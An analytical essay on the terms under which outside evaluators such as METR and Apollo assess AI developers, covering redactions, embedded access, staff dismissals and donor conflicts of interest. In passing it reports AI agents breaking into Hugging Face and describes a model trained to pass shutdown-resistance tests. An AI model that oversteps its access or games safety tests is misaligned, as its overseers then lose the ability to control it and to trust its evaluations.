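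Evaluators can also publish honestly under terms that leave readers unsure what is missing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report. Under their agreement, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. But if Anthropic had used its veto, few outsiders would have known the review existed.

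### The embedded-evaluator agreements

That review appeared on 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Evaluators reached several agreements to work inside developers in the second half of 2026, and the terms varied widely.

| Agreement | Length and access | Developer's control over publication | Can the evaluator explain redactions? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
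| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Three weeks; code, documents and some technical staff | Broad public summary only; OpenAI may redact sensitive information | No | None for METR; unclear for Redwood |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Evaluator needs Anthropic's permission | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed | Unclear | Unclear |
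| METR at Anthropic, highest tier, from October | No reported end date; close to an employee's access | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories | Yes, and METR may dispute them | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Yes | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI, November | Length unclear; records and saved versions from one large training run | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Unclear | None |
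| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Six weeks; OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions | Unclear | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Length unclear; the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Unclear | Unclear |

The pilot by METR and Redwood Research most tightly restricted what the public could learn. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Both researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI got a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary.

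Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI used its right to redact. METR took no fee for the pilot, but neither it nor Redwood could independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although evaluators had been free to do so in some previous evaluations. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

### Anthropic's three tiers

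Anthropic has given METR more access than OpenAI did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or criminals. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions. Six METR researchers now have about as much access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

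METR also has a stronger right to publish than it had in the summer pilot at OpenAI. Anthropic has given up its power to block METR's assessments and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's internal design. METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material.

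METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News reports that evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier see less but can publish without the company's approval, while those in the lowest tier need its permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so its policy of publishing its own reports gives readers limited protection in its work with Anthropic.

Anthropic says that an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial part of this standard. The operational part is less clear, because METR's researchers use Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools. If Anthropic withdrew this access, METR would survive, but it would have to stop this work, which no other company could replace.

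Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but the law requires banks to accept their inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but model architecture is among the subjects they shouldn't discuss, because the company thinks the risk of a leak is high. Some researchers worry that new architectures will make it harder for people to monitor how a model reasons. If they are right, an evaluator may need to know about the architecture, which Anthropic has a good commercial reason to keep secret.

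### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would offer assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

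Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months and write two reports, one on what training encourages models to do and the other on testing, internal use and detection. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data just because it might be unfavourable.

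OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reported. Information from employees then has to pass a further test before Apollo can publish it. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation, which amounts to this:

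1. Apollo can publish the information if it can establish the finding independently.
2. If it can't, it needs a formal attestation, or confirmation, from OpenAI.
3. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI's plans with METR were less settled when it announced them. It said it intended to conduct two assessments with METR, but had only preliminarily agreed to the one on monitoring. The other concerns OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The largest run is a reasonable place to look for problems, but METR can't compare it with runs it doesn't see.

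The other two agreements are narrower. ITPro reports that Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Payment explains little of the variation between these agreements. METR took no fee from either company, but in October it was allowed to explain redactions at Anthropic and not those from its summer pilot at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI gave the right to explain redactions to Apollo, a for-profit company that generally charges for assessments. Because METR refuses fees, it could reject bad terms without losing income. None of these agreements shows it doing so, but if an evaluator rejected a developer's terms in private, there would be no agreement to examine.

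### Apollo's objections to its own pilot

Apollo accepted OpenAI's terms but said publicly that they fell short. It called the pilot an ambitious first step. But according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo also argued that a truly independent evaluation requires the same access as an employee, including to any data, logs and documents that a developer might prefer to hide.

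John Steidley of the research group Palisade has given an example of why outsiders need to see a model's training data. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, the developer may have made it safer in general or may have trained it to do well on that kind of test, and the score would look the same in either case.

By early December Apollo was more critical. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, the safety group that had criticised the programme in November, also doubted that Apollo could get a definitive result. Transluce said its own access was not comparable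 to an employee's.

This criticism is good evidence that an evaluator can speak out while it still depends on a developer for access. Apollo made it before the pilot ended, with months of work at stake. But complaining about access takes less courage than publishing a damaging finding about a model, and it protects Apollo's reputation if Apollo finds nothing. The criticism also suggests that Apollo had little bargaining power, since it would presumably rather have negotiated better terms than complained publicly.

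Apollo had some bargaining power because OpenAI benefited from its participation, whatever Apollo later reported. OpenAI could cite the four agreements as progress on its White House commitments before anyone had published a finding. But if Apollo alone had refused, OpenAI could still have announced three assessors. Evaluators would have much more power if they agreed on minimum terms and all refused anything worse, which is roughly what the AI Evaluator Forum's standard could help them do.

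In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

Developers also have reasons for caution besides hiding bad results. Some fear that assessors will carry trade secrets to competitors, and METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information, but a company might reasonably hesitate to give any outside group its most valuable files. These concerns justify escorts and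 company laptops better than they justify preventing an evaluator from mentioning that a redaction exists.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For that investigation, OpenAI had let METR staff and a Redwood researcher work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

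Korbak and Balesni both said OpenAI had linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

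OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It did not explain what they had done, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

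According to the *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with the researcher to disappear. The three said they had never received a written explanation of which information they had supposedly mishandled.

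Outsiders can't settle this dispute. Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might anyone cautious. OpenAI may be withholding the details to protect the employees' privacy or to conceal a weak case. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, though he attributes this to OpenAI's track record rather than to new evidence.

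Some of the damage to evaluators is the same whichever side is right. An employee who hears that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR, and doesn't know what they did wrong, has a reason to say less. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, raising this fear and urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

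Apollo's list of approved employees could reduce this fear, because someone on the list knows that the conversation is allowed. But it also lets OpenAI choose which employees the assessors can speak to freely. If an employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem isn't on the list, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. Anthropic's approach of naming the forbidden subjects and encouraging conversation about everything else seems better for both employees and evaluators, provided the forbidden subjects stay few.

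Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI included METR in its November announcement, less than six weeks later, so the company did not end the relationship. Korbak was still dissatisfied, arguing that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access rather than a specific job.

### Whether readers can allow for published limits

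Evaluators could reply that restrictions do little harm as long as readers know about them. METR disclosed how it had handled redactions and unflattering claims, and Apollo can explain where OpenAI refused to help. Readers can then trust the reports a little less or ignore the affected parts.

This reply is strongest when the evaluator can point to a specific gap. Suppose Apollo's staff learn ten important facts from OpenAI employees, five favourable to the company and five unfavourable, and can't confirm any of them independently. OpenAI confirms four of the favourable facts, withholds the fifth to protect a trade secret, and declines to confirm any of the unfavourable ones. If Apollo couldn't mention the refusals, readers would see only four pieces of good news. Because Apollo can mention them, readers also learn that OpenAI declined to confirm six other facts. A reader who knew how OpenAI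 behaved would conclude that each of the six had an 83% chance of being unfavourable.

OpenAI could weaken that inference by refusing more often. If it confirmed only two of the favourable facts and cited security to withhold the other three, the chance that a given withheld fact was unfavourable would fall to five in eight, or 63%. If it refused to confirm anything, a refusal would carry no information, but OpenAI would lose nearly all the public reassurance that Apollo's report could provide.

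A general warning is much less useful. METR's readers know that it sometimes left out unflattering claims, so they know which way the report might be biased. They don't know whether METR left out two claims or 40, or which company each one concerned.

METR tried to help by stating that, apart from the exceptions it marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement to rely on this statement, so it does little to reassure anyone who suspects that METR's need for access has affected that judgement.

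Readers also can't allow for a warning they haven't seen. An official who hears that METR assessed four leading companies may never learn that any of them could have withdrawn without any public record. Even a careful reader can't recover what a company removed. If Apollo can't tell whether a model would work against its developers, an excellent explanation of why will stop people from treating the pilot as reassurance, but they still won't know whether the model is safe.

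Readers shouldn't trust METR less than a group that says nothing about its terms of access. METR's disclosures make it look less independent, but they are also some evidence that it is trying to be honest. If donors and journalists punished METR for them, other evaluators would learn to keep their own concessions private.

An outside reviewer could test how much the restrictions distort what the public reads. METR and Redwood's 61-page report on OpenAI, for example, has a public summary. A government institute or another evaluator could read both under a confidentiality agreement and publish a single judgement on whether the summary gave a fair impression of the full report. OpenAI would have to allow this, but the reviewer wouldn't need to reveal anything OpenAI had redacted.

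## Whether donors who own shares in AI companies compromise the groups they fund

METR can refuse money from developers, but some of the philanthropists who fund AI safety work own shares in a developer. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both invested early in Anthropic and fund groups that study AI companies. An equity-linked donor, meaning one whose wealth includes shares in an AI developer, gets richer when that developer does well and could lose money when a group they fund publishes something damaging about the developer.

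A critic who thinks this has compromised a group needs to show three things:

- The donor has a financial reason to want favourable reports.
- The donor could seriously hurt the group by leaving.
- The donor used that power, or the group softened its work for fear that the donor would.

Share ownership is the easiest of these to document, so most public criticism concentrates on it and infers the rest.

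A group may lose little when an AI company's shares fall, even if its donor owns many of them. Elm, an invented evaluator, gets $5 million a year from a foundation with $10 billion in assets, including $7 billion in one developer's shares. The foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year. If Elm publishes a report that lowers the developer's value by 1%, the foundation loses $70 million and has $3.5 million a year less to give. If it spreads the cut evenly, Elm loses $35,000 a year, which is little reason to soften a report. But if the foundation ends the grant in response, Elm loses $5 million a year. Nearly all the pressure on Elm therefore comes from how the donor might react, unless the report is so damaging that the developer collapses. In that case the foundation would lose 70% of its assets, and Elm's grant would fall to $1.5 million even if the foundation didn't retaliate.

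Some donors have moved their shares in an AI developer into a foundation and can no longer profit from them personally. But a philanthropist who thinks her grants prevent disasters can still want the share price to rise so that the foundation can make more of them. She may also have a reason to welcome harsh reports about the developer's competitors.

### The donors and their shares

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good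 Ventures, so roughly four-fifths came from the couple.

Coefficient's share of all funding for AI safety is harder to establish. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts its grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. But the essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for every cause since 2011, which can't be right. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient's predecessor gave more than $580 million to build the field. If the essay's estimate left out only the difference between $336 million and $580 million, Coefficient's share would be 43% to 54%.

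A funder that large has power over grantees whether or not it owns any shares. The essay quotes the founder of Coordinal Research as saying that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient declined the founder's request for $1 million, so the founder isn't a neutral source, but Coefficient has also said that the field needs more funders.

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and sits on its board as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the essay credits with $150 million in grants since 2019. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* reports that the Omidyar Network bought about 50,000 Anthropic shares and that the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth in March 2024. Unlike Elm's foundation, whose wealth depends on its developer, neither relies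 on Anthropic for its wealth, so small holdings like these are much less worrying.

The next donors may be Anthropic's own founders and staff. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth but named no recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the pledge could come to $37.8 billion. Less than 0.2% of that sum would match everything METR raised in its record half-year.

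Much of this money can't be donated until donors can sell their shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, and by late October it had filed its registration document with the US securities regulator, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that new philanthropic assets, mostly from listings by Anthropic and OpenAI, could reach $370 billion. The article predicts that Coefficient will be one of the two main channels for the new giving. The Next Web reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it is Anthropic's foundation.

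Many Anthropic employees also plan to give, but they have been slow to sell their shares. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell. So many of these donors will still own a lot of Anthropic stock when they start giving. On its face, METR's ban on gifts from employees wouldn't cover a gift to a pooled fund whose managers later chose METR unprompted.

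Anthropic has also contributed stock directly. Mowshowitz mentions a 5% contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the shares were worth about $48 billion at the valuation of May 2026. An evaluator that took a grant from such a fund would be taking developer money indirectly, even if independent trustees awarded the grant.

### The dispute over METR's donors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators such as METR should work inside AI companies. Within days Kevin Bass, a Substack author, published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) claimed that METR depended on the rising value of Anthropic shares and called for a congressional investigation. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos. The evidence supports some of his claims much better than others.

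| Bass's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a foundation | Moskovitz says that all his shares are in "our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | This matches the top of a range of estimates |
| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, and groups private investments under general headings |
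| The foundation's money pays for METR | METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies |
| The same money pays for journalism about AI risk | Coefficient gave the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism $3.7 million |

Bass's valuation seems to come from Forbes, which estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% is $7.7 billion, so Bass apparently treated the upper limit as the value. His claim about the portfolio isn't absurd, given that Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets. If that total included the Anthropic shares at $500 million, and nothing else has changed since, revaluing them at $7.7 billion would make them about 45% of the portfolio. This assumes that Good Ventures holds the shares. Berger said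 that they did not literally go to Coefficient, which doesn't establish exactly where they are.

Bass's argument is weakest where it connects this money to METR. METR ends its list of supporters with "many others", so a funder missing from the list may still have given it a grant. Its predecessor also received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) in 2022. But the funders METR names include Pew, Packard and several others with no obvious reliance on Anthropic, so Bass's claim that METR can't afford to disrupt Anthropic's growth goes well beyond his evidence.

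Tallinn, whom Bass's post doesn't mention, is a better-documented link. METR says it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so an Anthropic investor has very probably helped to fund METR. METR doesn't publish the amount, so outsiders can't judge whether losing it would hurt the organisation.

According to Protos, METR says in its published conflict-of-interest policy that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". The statement about payment rebuts the claim about a payroll, but it doesn't address the possibility that a donor's wealth gives METR a reason to be lenient.

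If donors' shares affected METR's work, one would expect its reviews of Anthropic to be gentle. In May 2026, METR wrote that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, the sort of detail a lenient reviewer would have let pass. However, according to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology of one Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk is low. An honest reviewer could easily reach that verdict, but so could one who criticised the details and avoided challenging the conclusion that mattered most to investors.

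Bass also argued that Anthropic's allies pay for alarm about AI and then for the evaluators who are supposed to deal with it. A few days later Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar point about other organisations that warn of AI's dangers. Funding alarm is a strange way to raise an AI company's value, because frightened legislators might restrict its products. Bass answers that Anthropic hopes for regulation it can turn to its advantage. That is possible, but people who sincerely think AI is dangerous would fund the same journalists and evaluators, so the pattern of grants can't show the motive.

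The argument about donors' shares applies more strongly to Epoch AI, which was largely left out of the dispute. Epoch relies heavily on Coefficient and publishes scores that compare Anthropic's models with those of its competitors. Epoch's main donor probably relies on money from a couple who gave their Anthropic shares to charity, while OpenAI is one of Epoch's clients. These interests favour rival companies, but they won't necessarily cancel out. There is no evidence that Coefficient has ever tried to change one of Epoch's findings.

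### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has since joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants. But even if Moskovitz sold all his Anthropic shares, people at Coefficient might still not want to hurt a former colleague's company.

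METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared office that also hosts some developers' staff (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit somebody they have dated or lived with. His other objections, that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, would remain even if METR had better donors.

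Former employees pose a milder version of the same difficulty. METR recently hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Someone who has just left Anthropic knows where to look for problems there, but may also have to criticise the work of friends. Not all former employees are fond of their old employer, and some leave because they are worried about it.

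Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, treats money and personal ties as parts of one structure. He maps the connections between developers, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. His examples include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and then at Longview Philanthropy, which helps fund METR, before co-founding the evaluation group Guidelight. METR's conflict policy asks staff whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks METR and its peers should ask the same question about their funders.

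That seems fair, and he anticipates the reply that the shares now belong to charities. He asks how people would feel if oil investors funded charities that set up the groups inspecting oil companies. Most would be suspicious. His other comparisons fit less well. For tobacco, he cites a foundation that Philip Morris itself funded, which is closer to a developer's grant than to a shareholder's gift. A map of connections also can't show how much each one matters, because a former adviser and a donor who supplies half the budget each appear as a single line.

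### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI is a useful test case because it ranks companies, which METR has tried to avoid. It scores 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's primary funder, that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and gives input on the rating method, and that it publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. If that is right, SaferAI takes money from a donor who owns shares in AI companies and advice on its rating method from an employee of a company it rates.

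Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, as one would expect if they favoured a donor's investment. But SaferAI has also lowered the company's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. (The essay refers to three downgrades, but these scores show only two.) A group that wanted to please an Anthropic investor would be unlikely to give the company about a third of the available marks and keep lowering its score.

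The falling scores are weaker evidence of independence than they look. A customer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI cares mostly about which is safer, so first place could be valuable to Anthropic even with a poor mark. An adviser could also bias the ratings by persuading SaferAI to give more weight to something Anthropic already did well. Anthropic would then benefit even if SaferAI scored every company honestly. But Anthropic may simply have better safety practices than its competitors.

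Outsiders could check SaferAI's scores because it publishes its method, which is not true of most tests of unreleased models. A university group with no ties to Anthropic could score the companies again, removing their names from the documents where possible, and vary the weights to see how easily Anthropic loses first place. If Anthropic led under every sensible weighting, Tallinn's shares would matter much less to readers. Publishing a conflict policy would be even easier, and SaferAI has no obvious reason to delay it.

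### The case for letting worried investors pay

Early investors in AI who worried about its dangers were among the few people willing to fund safety research before it became fashionable. Without Moskovitz and Tallinn, some of the evaluators whose independence people now question might not exist. Investors who fund safety research also argue that leading AI founders can raise money elsewhere, so declining to invest wouldn't stop them. They add that their gains let them give more, and that those gains are largest when AI advances quickly, which is when safety research most needs the money.

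The Next Web warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI will shrink just as the case for checking it grows stronger. That would be true if the shares fell because a model had caused a disaster, but if they fell because AI turned out to be less capable than people hoped, a smaller budget would do little harm. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety groups lost about $32 million a year in grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Transformer reports the view that gifts funded by legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be clawed back, unlike gifts from FTX. Even so, evaluators could lose future grants if the shares fell.

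The claim that nobody else will pay was stronger in 2017 than it is now, at least for well-known groups. METR's supporters include large foundations that made their money long before Anthropic existed. More importantly, the defence justifies equity-linked donors funding AI safety, but not funding the groups that judge those donors' investments. Anthropic's shareholders could pay for mathematical research, training programmes and other work that outsiders can check or that passes no judgement on Anthropic. Other donors could then move some of their money to evaluators, so the same total would support the same work with fewer conflicts of interest.

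This swap would be harder for small or new evaluators, which take whatever funding they can get. An evaluator that would close without Tallinn's money should probably accept it and disclose it.

### What donors and grantees could do

Selling the shares is the most complete remedy for the financial conflict. It hasn't always been possible, since shareholders in a private company may need its permission to sell. Barnes had to wait for occasional chances to sell her OpenAI shares. Selling is much easier once a company is listed, but it can still cost a charity a lot. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold their $500 million stake in early 2025, they would have given up a gain of up to $7.2 billion, most of which could have gone to good causes. They could reasonably decide that losing that money was worse than the suspicion their shares created, particularly if they stopped funding Anthropic's evaluators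 instead of selling.

A complete ban on shares also becomes impractical once developers are listed. Anyone with an ordinary index fund already owns a little of Google and Meta, both of which METR has assessed, and would soon own a little of Anthropic if it listed. A sensible rule would set a threshold, because a foundation with 0.2% of its assets in a developer has almost nothing to gain from a favourable report, while one with 45% clearly stands to gain.

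A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are, works badly for a single large holding. Moskovitz would know what he had put into the trust and could follow Anthropic's value in the newspapers. He would stop knowing whether he still owned the shares only after the trustee had been free to sell them for some time.

Recusal can limit the power of donors who own shares in AI companies. Coefficient could let donors without such shares decide on all its grants to evaluators. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, about 15 times the contributions METR received in 2024. Some of those donors may own AI shares too, so Coefficient would have to ask. Recusal could also help with personal ties, as when METR keeps somebody off a review of a close friend's team. But METR is small, and a strict rule might exclude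 the people who understand the subject best.

A single donor is less able to hurt a group that has many donors, but this doesn't help if they all hold Anthropic shares. A donor can also give up some power by paying in advance. If the foundation that funds Elm gave it $15 million for three years and couldn't take the money back, Elm could publish harsh reports for two years before it needed to think about renewal.

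Disclosure is the easiest remedy, though readers need more than a list of names. AVERI and METR both name donors without giving amounts. At the front of a report, an evaluator could state how much of its income comes from each large donor and how much of that donor's wealth is in the company under review. For Elm's foundation, the share of wealth would be 70%. Some donors would refuse to reveal this figure, and an evaluator could reasonably decline to spend those donors' money on assessments of companies in which they might own shares.
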